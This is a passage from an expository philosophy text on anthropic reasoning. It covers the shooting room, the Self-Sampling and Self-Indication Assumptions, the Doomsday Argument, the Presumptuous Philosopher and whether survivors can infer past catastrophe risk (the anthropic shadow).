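A higher cap increases the contrast. With a cap of 200 batches, a bystander should be 99.6% confident that the game will end in a shooting. But if everyone in a sufficiently large pool was equally likely to get each place in the queue, someone who is called should be about 97% confident that the game will *not* end that way. The reason is again size-biased sampling, since the few safe games contain nearly all the entrants. As the cap rises, an entrant's credence that her game will end in a shooting approaches 5/162,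 and 5/162 × 9/10 = 1/36.

### When the game has no cap

If the executioner can go on for ever and never runs out of people, he will eventually roll a double six with probability 1. Tracy then seems to learn nothing from the news that the game has ended, so it is no longer clear how she could move from 1/36 to 90%. If she learned which batch George was in, she would say 1/36, whichever it was. If she learned how many batches there were, she would say 90% or more, provided that George was equally likely to have any place in the queue. Her credence can't be an average of the first set of answers and also an average of the second.

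Bartha and Hitchcock trace the problem to the assumption that all the places are equally likely, which an ordinary probability distribution can't satisfy. Ordinary probabilities are *countably additive*, meaning that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. If every place had probability 0, the sum would be 0, and if each had the same positive probability, the sum would be infinite. The sum has to be 1, so George must be more likely to have an early place than a sufficiently late one. For every distribution of this kind, Tracy's credence is exactly 1/36, and the argument for 90% fails.

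They find it unsatisfying that George should have to favour early places when he knows nothing about his own, so they also construct a model that drops countable additivity and treats all places alike. In this model both answers are right. The probability that the game ends is 1 beforehand, but falls to 5/162 given that George enters. News that the game is over therefore raises Tracy's credence in his death from 1/36 to 90%. But George must then be 97% confident, on entering, that the executioner will roll for ever without a double six.

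William Eckhardt offered a different diagnosis in 1997, using a $100 bet instead of an execution. According to *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, he thought a player who hasn't yet lost shouldn't treat herself as a random pick from all the players. Until the dice are rolled, her probability of ending up among the losing 90% is only about 3%. The share of players who lose isn't a guide to her own chance, because the game stops only when a batch loses. He is right about the bet, which is a good one at the time. Bartha and Hitchcock note the same difficulty in drug trials. Doctors may have to stop a treatment that seems to be failing but continue one that seems to help, so the recorded success rate may not match the drug's true chance of working.

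*Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* objects that Eckhardt also seems to let a player become 90% confident, once the series is over, that she has lost. She knows from the start that the series will end, so she would hold a credence of 1/36 while knowing that she will soon reason soundly to at least 90%. Unlike Beauty's change in credence, hers can't be explained by losing track of the day.

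The paper also criticises both of Bartha and Hitchcock's models. In the first, people with the same evidence should all favour the same early places, which exposes them as a group to a sure loss. If 100 people each gave probability 1/2 to being first in the queue and bet a dollar on it at even odds, at least 99 would lose. Adlam's reply about the Dungeon could also be made here, since a sure loss for the group need not concern a player who cares only about her own winnings. The second model faces a more damaging criticism. It gives an entrant a probability of only 1/360 that her batch will survive and the next one will be shot, when two rolls of fair dice would make it 35/36 × 1/36, or about 1/37. Bartha and Hitchcock designed this model to respect the chance of the first roll, but it does not match the known chance of the second.

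According to the paper, the paradox depends on an infinite expected number of players. Each batch after the second adds about 9.7 times as much to the expected total as the one before, because it is ten times as large and only slightly less likely to be called. Without a cap, the expected numbers of players and losers are both infinite, so the ratio that gave 1/36 is undefined.

Reversing the odds removes the problem even if the game has no cap. Suppose a batch loses on anything except a double six. The expected number of players is then only 35/26, or about 1.35. A player should be 13/18 confident that she will turn out to be the only player, in which case she lost. If there were others, a tenth of the players won. Her probability of winning is therefore 5/18 × 1/10 = 1/36, which matches the chance of a double six. With these batch sizes, the expected number of players is finite and the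 two ways of reasoning agree whenever a batch's chance of winning is below 1/10.

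## What do the rules imply when the numbers are very large?

Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and one person is created if it lands heads, two if it lands tails. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) gives a credence in heads of 1/2 and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) gives 1/3, and neither answer looks absurd. But when one outcome creates a million times as many people as the other, each rule can make a person almost certain how a fair coin landed. The best-known example is an argument about human extinction.

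### The Doomsday Argument

Brandon Carter originated the Doomsday Argument, and John Leslie developed it at length. Thomas gives a version with round numbers. Humanity has a 1/2 chance of dying out early, after 100 billion people have lived, and a 1/2 chance of lasting much longer, with 100 quadrillion people in all. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person to be born. How confident should you be that humanity will die out early?

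Suppose that SSA's reference class is everyone who ever lives. The probability of being the 70 billionth person is then 1 in 100 billion if humanity dies out early and 1 in 100 quadrillion if it doesn't. Your birth rank is a million times as probable if humanity dies out early, so if you started with even odds on early doom, they rise to a million to 1. Even if you had started with a credence of only one in a million, it would rise to about 1/2.

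Under SIA, before you know your birth rank, your odds are a million to 1 in favour of late doom, because a million times as many people would exist if doom came late. Learning your rank exactly cancels this factor of a million.

| Rule | Odds on early doom before you know your rank | Odds on early doom once you know it |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| SIA | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 |

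The cancellation works for populations of any size, because SIA multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its population and learning one's birth rank divides it by the same number. Dennis Dieks first made this reply in 1992, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock later arrived at it independently.

Nobody discovers her birth rank after a period of total ignorance. Thomas points out that if you know that whether doom comes early or late depends only on a future event, you have already ruled out any rank above 100 billion, so learning your exact rank should hardly change your credence. The argument concerns what you should believe given that you live early, not how you would react to a surprise.

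Thomas reaches 1/2 without SIA. There is exactly one 70 billionth person however things turn out, so by his version of the Principal Principle your credence should match the chance. It follows that someone who didn't know her rank should have been extremely confident of late doom. Thomas doesn't find this very worrying, because someone with no idea who or when she was would be in such a strange position that we have little sense of what she ought to believe.

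### Who else might have existed?

Suppose a thousand species each face the same fair toss. About 500 die out early, and each of the thousand has one 70 billionth member. Half of those members belong to short-lived species, so someone who knows only that she is the 70 billionth of her kind should give early doom a credence of about 1/2. SSA gives the same answer if the reference class includes every species. With Thomas's numbers, SSA's odds on early doom are a million to 1 if humans are alone, about 333,000 to 1 if there is one other species, about 2 to 1 if there are 19 others, and nearly even if there are thousands.

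Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, finds it very strange that our prospects should depend on species we may never be able to contact. A defender of SSA can reply that the other species affect only what we should believe, not what will happen. We often learn about distant places by studying nearby ones, so our beliefs about the two have to be connected.

Olum also asks what sort of experiment our existence resembles. An experimenter with a large pool of subjects tosses a fair coin. She fills rooms 1 to 10 if it lands heads and rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. If she draws her subjects at random, being in a room at all makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, and finding that your room number is 10 or lower returns the probability of heads to 1/2. But if she was always going to include you, being in a room is no evidence about the coin, and a room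 number of 10 or lower should make you 99% confident of heads.

The Doomsday Argument requires existing to be like having a guaranteed place in the experiment. But the experimenter can guarantee places to at most ten people, since there are only ten places if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the other 990 occupants had no guarantee, so they can't reason as those ten do. No group of humans has such a guarantee, so Olum concludes that existing is like being drawn at random. His argument works well against the guaranteed place but is less convincing in favor of the random draw, because existence may resemble neither.

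Another comparison favours SIA more directly. A machine creates ten people in the dark, one in a red room and nine in blue rooms. An hour later it tosses a fair coin, killing the nine if it lands heads and the one if it lands tails. If you are still alive, both rules give 90% confidence that you are in a blue room and that the coin landed tails. Now suppose the machine tosses first and never creates the people it would have killed. SIA still gives 90%, but SSA gives 50%. The versions differ in whether the missing people first lived for an hour, and it is hard to see why that should affect your confidence.

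### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA favours theories with more observers. This weighting cancels the Doomsday Argument, but it is less welcome where there is no opposing shift to cancel. In Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA, physicists in the year 2100 have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. Both describe a finite universe, one with a trillion trillion observers and the other with a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence so far favours neither. The physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely.

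Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, regard this as close to a refutation of SIA. The Doomsday Argument can't cancel SIA's weighting here, because the philosopher doesn't know her birth rank among all the observers in the universe. Monton has tried to construct a Doomsday Argument that doesn't need a birth rank, but Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, argues that Monton's attempt fails.

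Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories were about equally likely beforehand. But he suggests that a theory might deserve less credence the larger the universe it describes. Suppose a crank claims that every planet has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ copies on "other planes". Under SIA you must believe him unless your initial credence was below 1 in that number. Olum compares this to a stranger who promises to repay your dollar many times over tomorrow. If no promise, however large, would persuade you to hand over the dollar, your credence that he will pay must shrink at least as fast as the promised sum grows.

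Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists prefer theories with few assumptions, not theories with little matter, and that cosmologists readily accept enormous universes. They also describe two theories in which the universe is the same size, but the density of observers is a trillion times higher in one than in the other. A penalty for size doesn't help in that case. Penalizing theories for their number of observers would help, but it would also cancel SIA's weighting and bring back the Doomsday Argument.

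In the story, the philosopher bets on the theory with more observers, loses, and bets on it again, because she thinks it more likely that the experiment gave a misleading result, a one-in-a-million event, than that her theory is false. The result does lower her confidence, reducing her odds from a trillion to 1 to a million to 1. A second independent result against her theory would make the odds even, and a third would make them a million to 1 against it. She therefore needs three experiments to become as confident that the theory is false as a physicist who started at even odds would be after one. She could also object that the story makes her lose a bet that, by her own reasoning, she was almost certain to win.

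Olum discusses another of Leslie's objections to SIA. An astronomer proposes that planets form only in a narrow ring of the galaxy, and we then discover that the Sun lies in that ring. Under SIA, the theory starts at a disadvantage to the view that planets are everywhere, because it implies far fewer observers. The discovery only removes that disadvantage, even though it seems to support the theory strongly. Olum admits that this is counterintuitive, but points out that if both kinds of galaxy existed in equal numbers, half of the planets in that part of a galaxy would be in planet-poor galaxies.

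SSA can also override the physicists' judgment. Suppose both theories place Earth at the centre of a finite universe, and observers elsewhere can tell that they aren't at the centre. SIA favours a theory only for having more observers who might be you. Both theories have one Earth, so SIA leaves the odds even. Under SSA, with all observers in the reference class, the theory with *fewer* observers becomes a trillion times as likely as the other, because we make up a larger share of its population.

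Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, credits the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with showing that SSA is presumptuous too, and gives a similar example. Archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of people just like us lived in prehistoric times. A philosopher who follows SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, because if so many people had lived before us, we would be very unlikely to come so late.

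Adelstein reports that Carlsmith also points out that nobody should be certain of SIA. If the presumptuous philosopher is 90% confident in it and gives 10% to a view on which the two theories are equally likely, a simple average gives the theory with fewer observers a probability of about 5%. That is still low, but high enough that an experiment could easily change her mind.

### A toss or a theory?

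It matters whether the two populations are outcomes of a known chance or predictions of rival theories. If both universes exist, nearly all observers live in the larger one, and Olum, Leslie and Bostrom agree that someone who can't tell which she is in should be almost certain she is in the larger. If a fair coin determined which universe exists, Thomas's Proportionality still gives odds of a trillion to 1 in favor of the larger, provided her evidence fits a trillion times as many observers there as in the smaller. Thirders are committed to much the same answer, because they should be almost certain of tails if Beauty wakes a trillion times on tails.

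The rival theories involve no coin toss, so the physicists can say that when they gave each theory a probability of 1/2, they had already considered everything they know, including that they exist. They then have no reason to multiply each theory's probability by its population. They can't say this about the coin, because its chance was already 1/2 before anyone existed to know about it.

Thomas thinks that when we judge how plausible a theory is, we usually assume we know our own place in the world. He compares us to an angel in heaven who knows exactly where he is and considers how the universe might be without looking at it. If the physicists' judgement is of this kind, it works like a chance. It blocks the Doomsday Argument for someone who knows her birth rank, but it supports the presumptuous philosopher if her evidence fits far more observers on one theory. If their judgement is meant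 for someone who doesn't know who she is, the philosopher is wrong, but the Doomsday Argument succeeds unless SIA or something similar blocks it. Treating the question as one about theories therefore gives the physicists more room to resist the philosopher, but it doesn't solve both problems.

### Adam, Eve and Quantum Joe

SSA's conflict with chance is easiest to see when the chance event is still to come. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom imagines that Adam and Eve, the first two people, know they will have billions of descendants if Eve has a child. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy, reasoning that if Eve conceives, they will turn out to have been the first two of billions, which is extremely improbable. If she doesn't, they are the only people who will ever exist, and were certain to be the first two.

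In another story, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve now have a foolproof way to produce a child, and they resolve to do so unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Bostrom also describes Quantum Joe, who knows that he is the first observer in the universe. Joe builds a device that outputs a random digit from 0 to 9 and connects it to a machine that will make 10,000 copies of him unless the digit is 0.

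The table assumes that Adam and Eve's child would bring the total to two billion people.

| Event | Chance | Credence under SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Eve doesn't conceive | 1/2 | 99.9999999% |
| A wounded deer passes the cave | 1/10,000 | 99.999% |
| Joe's device outputs 0 | 1/10 | 99.9% |

The odds that the deer will come by chance are 1 to 9,999, but being one of the first two people is a billion times as probable if there are never any others. Multiplying the odds by a billion makes them about 100,000 to 1 that the deer will come.

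Bostrom argues that this doesn't give Adam magical powers. His resolution is a sign that a deer will come, not a cause of it, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. An outsider who knew the same facts about the world should still give the deer a probability of 1 in 10,000, and if Adam had tried the scheme, he would almost certainly have seen no deer. SSA would have misled him, but any rule of probability misleads some people in unusual positions, and Adam's position as one of the first two humans is extremely unusual. Bostrom compares him to the few prisoners in the Dungeon whose cells are red.

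Adelstein answers that Adam would be unreasonable to expect the deer even if he turned out to be right. A rule that made people 90% confident of heads whenever they felt lucky would be bad even for those who went on to win.

Bostrom says that Joe's credence can differ from the known chance because his knowledge of his place among observers is inadmissible evidence. Lewis said the same about Beauty on Monday, and the objection to his argument applies here too. Joe knows exactly who and when he is, so by Thomas's principle his credence in a 0 should be 1/10.

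Leslie accepts the Doomsday Argument but not the serpent's advice. He thinks the reasoning works smoothly only if the relevant future is already as good as settled. Olum suggests that this is because, to make the reasoning literally correct, an experimenter would have to give you an equal chance of being in each of the thousand rooms if the toss went one way. But if she has to fill the first ten rooms before an undetermined toss, she can't yet know whether you should be in one of them. Bostrom doesn't think determinism matters. Schwarz gives an example that Leslie's reply doesn't cover. A device will destroy humanity if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure that humanity survives for millions of years if it is odd. The digit is already fixed, though nobody has been able to measure it, and the Doomsday reasoning implies that it is almost certainly even.

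### Changing the reference class

Bostrom also finds these results hard to accept. In his chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, he proposes sampling *observer-moments*, which are short stretches of an observer's life, and letting the reference class depend on what the observer knows at the time.

With the machine's coin, someone in the dark counts only moments spent in the dark, so her credence in heads is 1/2. After she sees the number 1, she counts only moments at which someone knows she is in Room 1. Whichever way the coin landed, everyone at those moments sees the number 1, so her credence stays at 1/2. Adam, Eve and Joe can similarly leave out later people, who will know how the chance event turned out.

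Bostrom had earlier called it incoherent to answer 1/2 both before and after the lights come on. He now argues that the occupant loses information as well as gaining some. In the dark, she knew that she was at a moment when she didn't know her room number, and that is no longer true once the lights are on. Her later credence therefore doesn't have to be her earlier one conditionalized on what she has learned.

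He also shows that the class can be too narrow. Suppose that two theories are equally likely and that there are three people on either one. On the first theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You have a black beard, which should raise your credence in the first theory to 2/3. But if you count only people with black beards, everyone in your class has a black beard on either theory, and your credence stays at 1/2. Likewise, in a universe so large that somebody mistakenly observes almost any result, a scientist who counted only observers with exactly her own evidence could never use a measurement to decide between two theories of such a universe.

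So you have to count people with different beards but not people who have seen different room numbers. Bostrom proposes that the class should contain relevantly similar observer-moments, and expects that people may reasonably disagree about which those are. But the main difference between the two cases is that the number of people is fixed in one and not in the other. Apart from producing the answers Bostrom wants, it is hard to see why this should change who is similar to whom.

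### Is SIA the only way out?

Ćirković (2001), in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, calls SIA an ad hoc hypothesis and says that anyone who wants to avoid the Doomsday Argument should look for another way to do it, but Adelstein argues that there is no other way.

Adelstein imagines an Adam who is the only person so far but doesn't know who he is or what year it is. Adam thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that the first human's descendants bring the total to 10 billion people. He then learns that he is the first human. If a larger population gave him no better chance of existing, he was 10 billion times as likely to learn this if the total is one. Suppose instead that God says Adam will have those descendants unless 20 fair coins all land heads. The chance of 20 heads is about one in a million, but by the same reasoning Adam should put the odds at about 9,500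 to 1 in favour of it.

Learning that you are early multiplies your odds that the population is small by the ratio of the larger possible population to the smaller one. To end up at the known chance after updating in the usual way, you must have started with odds lower by exactly that ratio, which are SIA's odds. The philosopher David Builes would instead let Adam keep the same credence when he learns his rank. Adelstein replies that Adam would then know beforehand that learning his rank might raise his credence in a large population but could never lower it.

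This is a powerful argument, but it doesn't rule out every alternative. It assumes that Adam spreads his credence evenly over the positions in each possible population, which Adlam says he needn't do. It also assumes ordinary conditionalization, which double halfers reject and which Bostrom thinks doesn't apply here. Even if we grant both assumptions, the argument supports SIA's odds but not its claim that existing is evidence, because Thomas's view gives the same odds without that claim.

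According to Adelstein, Ćirković has suggested that people like Adam should expect not to get into such situations, or not to carry out their plans. Adelstein replies with a less far-fetched case, in which a weapon will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50, and humanity faces few other threats. With the populations in Thomas's example, the odds under SSA would be about 20,000 to 1 in favor of 47.

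SIA can also override the chance of an event, but only if the event is in the past. Suppose a long run of royal flushes in a poker game a century ago would have made the universe vastly more populous. SIA makes it almost certain that the run occurred. Adelstein, citing Carlsmith, thinks it is reasonable to treat past and future events differently here, because we often infer unlikely past events from their effects. We believe Caesar crossed the Rubicon because this explains the evidence we have, whereas a future event can't have produced any of our present evidence. This difference is real, but it won't persuade someone who denies that her existence is the kind of evidence that needs explaining.

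To support that step, Adelstein imagines a googolplex of eggs, each of which would hatch into a different person. Either all of them hatch or only a few million do. If you hatch, you can reason that your egg was far more likely to hatch if they all did. Adelstein argues that it shouldn't matter whether the people in the eggs had a few seconds to think about this beforehand, or whether there were any eggs. The second claim is the doubtful one, because the eggs, like the frozen embryos, exist beforehand.

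SIA may also lead to its own doomsday argument, which Adelstein attributes to Katja Grace. We see no other civilizations, so something must prevent most planets from producing civilizations that spread widely. The obstacle might come before our stage, for example if complex cells rarely evolve, or after it, if civilizations tend to destroy themselves. If it comes after, more planets reach our stage, so SIA favours a later obstacle. Adelstein replies that this is bad news but not absurd, and that the argument may fail if the universe is infinite, because there would then be infinitely many people at our stage wherever the obstacle lies.

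### Infinite populations

If you start with any nonzero credence that the universe contains infinitely many people in your situation, SIA makes you certain that it does. The presumptuous philosopher could change her mind after three experiments, but no finite number of fallible experiments can overcome infinite odds. Adelstein accepts that SIA favours infinite populations and thinks it even supports the existence of every possible person. Adelstein argues that this is less strange than it sounds because some people already hold, for other reasons, views that might imply it, such as Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real or the belief that a good God would create everyone.

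Once SIA has ruled out finite populations, it is little help in choosing between infinite ones. Suppose a machine creates one infinite row of people on heads and two on tails. If the rows all had the same finite length, SIA would favour tails by 2 to 1. But one can pair the people in two infinite rows one-to-one with the people in a single infinite row. In that sense tails creates no more people than heads, and SIA gives no clear reason to favour it.

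SIA can break down even when every possible population is finite. Suppose you give probability 1/2 to a population of two, 1/4 to a population of four, 1/8 to a population of eight, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1. Under SIA, you multiply each probability by its population, which gives 1 every time, so the weights have no finite sum and can't be turned into credences. If you then learn that you are the first person, you divide each weight by its population, which gives back the original probabilities.

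SSA, by contrast, favors finite populations. We cannot pick evenly from an infinite sequence of people, as we saw in the shooting room. If we assign probability 0 to each birth rank in such a sequence, anyone who knows her rank must be certain that the population is finite.

Adelstein applies the same reasoning to a Beauty who may wake infinitely many times. On the first evening, someone will play a series of poker hands. If ten royal flushes come up in a row, the researchers won't wake Beauty again. Otherwise they will wake her every day for ever, with no memory of earlier days. A halfer of Lewis's kind who wakes and learns that it is the first day should be certain that the ten royal flushes are coming, because if the wakings went on for ever, the probability that today was the first day would have been 0.

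A thirder has a problem too. Before she learned that it was the first day, she was certain that the wakings would never end, and gave probability 0 to its being the first day. Ordinary conditionalization doesn't determine what she should believe after learning something to which she gave probability 0. Thomas's principle avoids this problem because it starts with the person who knows what day it is. Her evidence fits exactly one waking however the cards fall, so her credence in ten royal flushes should equal their tiny chance. His approach can also compare any two positions in an infinite population, although he doesn't claim that it solves all the problems infinite worlds raise.

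## What can survivors infer about the risks they survived?

In an example of Leslie's, fifty expert marksmen fire at a condemned prisoner and all miss. The prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss. Leslie found it inadequate to say that the misses need no explanation because the prisoner wouldn't be there to think about them if he had been hit.

Suppose a prisoner facing ten marksmen thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of a plot to spare him, and that a marksman who is trying to hit him misses one time in ten, independently of the others. All ten are certain to miss if there is a plot, but the chance that they all miss without one is 1/10¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. Surviving therefore multiplies the odds on a plot by 10 billion, from a million to 1 against to 10,000 to 1 in favour.

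### The prisoner and the bystander

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the prisoner cannot reason this way, because the calculation has to take into account that he could not have observed his own death. Given that he is observing anything, he is certain to find himself alive, whether or not there was a plot. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and his survival is no evidence, as with Eddington's net. A bystander could have seen him die, so she can still infer a plot.

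On this view, the prisoner and the bystander should still disagree about the marksmen after talking it over. In the greeting game, the guest and the caterer disagreed only because their evidence reached them in different ways. Here the bystander was watching this prisoner before anyone fired, and would have kept watching him if he had died. She seems to know nothing about the marksmen that he doesn't.

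Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, argues that Sober's position would also rule out obviously good inferences in everyday cases. He traces the mistake to what the prisoner treats as background information. The selection effect is only the conditional fact that *if* the prisoner observes anything after the shots, he is alive. The prisoner knew this beforehand, and it has no bearing on whether there was a plot. But he learned that he *is* observing something only because the bullets missed. If he treats that as background information too, he can learn nothing from his survival.

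Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that surviving a risk is evidence about how large it was. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and have to play again, with the same gun or the other one. Your probability of surviving the second round is 99.8% if you keep your gun and 0.2% if you switch. The two choices would be equally good if surviving were not evidence about which gun you had picked. Jonas Moss, who at first defended the opposite view in the comments on Crisford's essay, later withdrew his arguments.

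### The poisoned cake

Suppose someone has a coin that may be fair, may land heads three times in four, or may land tails three times in four. You consider the three equally likely. She tosses the coin and covers it. You eat a cake, then lift the cover and see tails. The table shows the average results if 1,200 people did this and those who saw tails then watched a second toss.

| Coin | People | See tails | See tails again |
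|---|---|---|---|
| Biased towards heads | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| Fair | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Biased towards tails | 400 | 300 | 225 |
| All | 1,200 | 600 | 350 |

Your credences in the three coins should therefore be 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and your credence that the next toss will land tails should be 350/600, or 7/12.

Now you find out that if the coin had landed heads, the cake would have contained a deadly poison, so you could never have seen heads. The only change to the table is that the 600 people who would have seen heads are dead. The 600 people who saw tails before still see tails, and 350 of them still see tails again, so your credences should not change. If you had known about the poison from the start, you could have inferred tails from being alive, and you would have learned nothing more by lifting the cover.

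The answers are also the same if you are created when the coin lands tails and nobody exists when it lands heads. SSA and SIA agree here because neither gives any weight to a world without observers.

### The anthropic shadow

Several writers have argued that survival distorts what we can learn about natural disasters. Our past can't include an eruption or asteroid impact that killed everyone, so such disasters may seem less likely than they are. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of events that destroy observers.

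The simplest model comes from Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. A catastrophe has probability *P* of happening during some period, and observers survive it with probability *Q*. Suppose that *P* is 1/2 and *Q* is 1/10. Out of 200 planets, about 100 have no catastrophe. The other 100 have one, and life survives on ten of them. That leaves 110 planets with observers, of which only ten, or one in 11, have a catastrophe in their past. In general, the probability that survivors have one behind them is

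***PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)**

Here the true probability of a catastrophe, 1/2, is 5.5 times this figure. Ćirković treats this factor as a measure of how badly survivors would underestimate the danger. He has in mind eruptions like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people, though this is disputed. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches 0, and he concludes that the past is no guide to events that nobody could survive.

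In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had made a similar claim about events that would sterilise or destroy a whole planet. Life on Earth has lasted for nearly 4 billion years. If such events struck a typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, the probability that a given planet would last 4 billion years would be about 1 in 10 to the power of 174,000. Tegmark and Bostrom argue, much as the prisoner does about the firing squad, that Earth's survival doesn't seem to rule out even that rate, because observers would always find themselves on a planet that had escaped so far.

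### Why the two effects cancel

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, answers in three steps:

1. The fact that life has survived for so long is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
2. Given that life has survived, the true rate of such events is probably higher than the rate in the record.
3. The two effects cancel, so a long record is a reliable guide to the true rate.

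In his model, a supervolcano erupts with probability *p* before each generation, and life survives each eruption with probability *q*. Jack belongs to the *n*th generation. He knows *q*, wants to estimate *p*, and counts *k* eruptions in the geological record. The probability of any particular history with *k* survived eruptions and *n* − *k* quiet periods is

***pᵏqᵏ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ**

When Jack compares two values of *p*, the factor *qᵏ* is the same for both and cancels, so how deadly the eruptions are doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining formula is the same as for a coin that has landed heads *k* times in *n* tosses, and it is highest when *p* is *k*/*n*.

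Suppose *q* is 1/10 and Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods. He might compare two values of *p*, the observed frequency of 1/11 and the 1/2 from Ćirković's example.

| Probability | If *p* = 1/11 | If *p* = 1/2 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 39.1% | 0.139% | 1/11, by a factor of 281 |
| One eruption, given that life survives | 9.9% | 38.6% | 1/2, by a factor of 3.9 |
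| Life survives and there is one eruption | 3.86% | 0.0537% | 1/11, by a factor of 72 |
| One eruption, if eruptions were harmless | 38.6% | 0.537% | 1/11, by a factor of 72 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. If *p* is 1/2, survivors can expect about one eruption in 11 periods, so someone who takes survival for granted will treat that record as evidence of a high rate. But survival is 281 times as probable on the lower rate. Taking both into account gives a factor of 72 in favor of the lower rate, the same as Jack would have found if eruptions never killed anyone. Thomas compares leaving out the first row to interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

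Crisford had earlier made the same point about a planet where each catastrophe may permanently turn the sky from blue to green instead of killing people. Inhabitants who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than expected from the true rate. Yet once they have counted their catastrophes, they learn nothing more about the rate from the colour of the sky.

If every eruption is fatal, Jack knows without examining the rocks that there haven't been any. The rocks can't add to his evidence, so his position looks like that of the man with the coarse net. Thomas replies that Jack already had strong evidence of a low eruption rate, because he knew he was in the *n*th generation. A net can also provide this kind of evidence. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, its coarse mesh suggests that the pond has no small fish.

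Jack shouldn't conclude that the chance of a fatal eruption is exactly zero. But someone who has seen a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row shouldn't conclude that heads is impossible either, and the coin case involves no selection effect.

Survivorship bias is a real danger when someone seeks out survivors. Thomas imagines a researcher who finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and observes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence that the diet is healthy, because he would probably have found ten such people even if the diet weren't healthy. If he had randomly chosen ten young people on the diet and they had all reached 100, that would be good evidence.

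### The view from Mars

Thomas introduces Jill to help decide which of these samples Jack resembles. Jill belongs to the *n*th generation on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies Earth's history and could have found that everyone there had died. She is in the bystander's position, and can estimate *p* from the frequency of eruptions as she would with a coin.

Jack and Jill can share almost everything they know, including the record of eruptions and the fact that they both exist. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Their shared evidence leaves each of them the same two possibilities, "I am Jack" and "I am Jill", whatever the value of *p*. Learning that he is Jack therefore gives him no reason to favour one value of *p* over another, so he should agree with Jill.

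An opponent could question two premises of this argument. One is that Jill should match her credences to the chances even though eruptions affect how many people there are. Thomas defends this with his version of the Principal Principle, but it conflicts with some forms of SSA. The other is that Jill was going to study Earth whether or not anyone survived there. If she had searched a thousand planets for one with living inhabitants, she would be more like the researcher who looked for centenarians.

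Will Howard raised a different objection in the online discussion after Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In his example, each player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back, and dies if the ball is red. After many rounds, each survivor must either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% risk of death. Every survivor has seen only green balls, so they will all choose to draw, whatever is in their jars. This looks like a bias that they could have predicted and should correct.

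An example shows why they shouldn't. Suppose that 1,000 players have jars with 20% red balls, another 1,000 have jars with 1%, and no player knows which kind she has. After 20 rounds, about 12 of the first group and 818 of the second are alive. All 830 choose to draw again, which is a mistake only for the 12 with 20% jars. The survivors' average risk is about 1.3%, far below 10%. Howard simulated his own game, found that ordinary Bayesian reasoning gave the best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

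### Many planets with one rate

The anthropic shadow is more plausible if there are many inhabited planets and the same unknown catastrophe rate applies to all of them, because some planets will then have survivors even if the rate is high.

In a comment on Rose's post, Trammell considered a planet with one inhabitant in a first period and, unless a catastrophe comes in between, one in a second period. The risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. You find yourself in the second period. The probability of survival is 1/2 if the risk is high and 9/10 if it is low, so your odds that the risk is high should be 5 to 9, a credence of 5/14. SSA and SIA both give this answer.

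Lukas Finnveden then added a second planet with the same risk, and the two rules gave different answers. The table extends his calculation to more planets and to a narrower reference class. It shows your credence that the risk is high, given that you are in the second period.

| Rule | One planet | Two planets | Very many planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| SSA, counting everyone | 35.7% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
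| SSA, counting only people in the second period | 35.7% | 43.1% | 50.0% |

So Thomas's cancellation is not exact under SSA when planets share a rate, but the higher figures in the middle row come from the Doomsday Argument. With very many planets, SSA already makes someone in the *first* period 55.9% confident of the high risk, more than a bystander would be, because early people make up a larger share of the population if most planets die early. Surviving into the second period then multiplies her odds of the high risk by 5/9, as it would for a bystander, and lowers her credence to 41.3%.

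Only the bottom row, with very many planets, removes the evidence altogether. Some people are bound to reach the second period, so if you count only those who do, being one of them tells you nothing about the risk. Crisford argues that the anthropic shadow needs both assumptions, the many planets and the restricted reference class, and that the reference class is harder to defend. Outside a toy model, it is unclear who lives at the "same" point in history as we do. The class might contain observers living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after language began.

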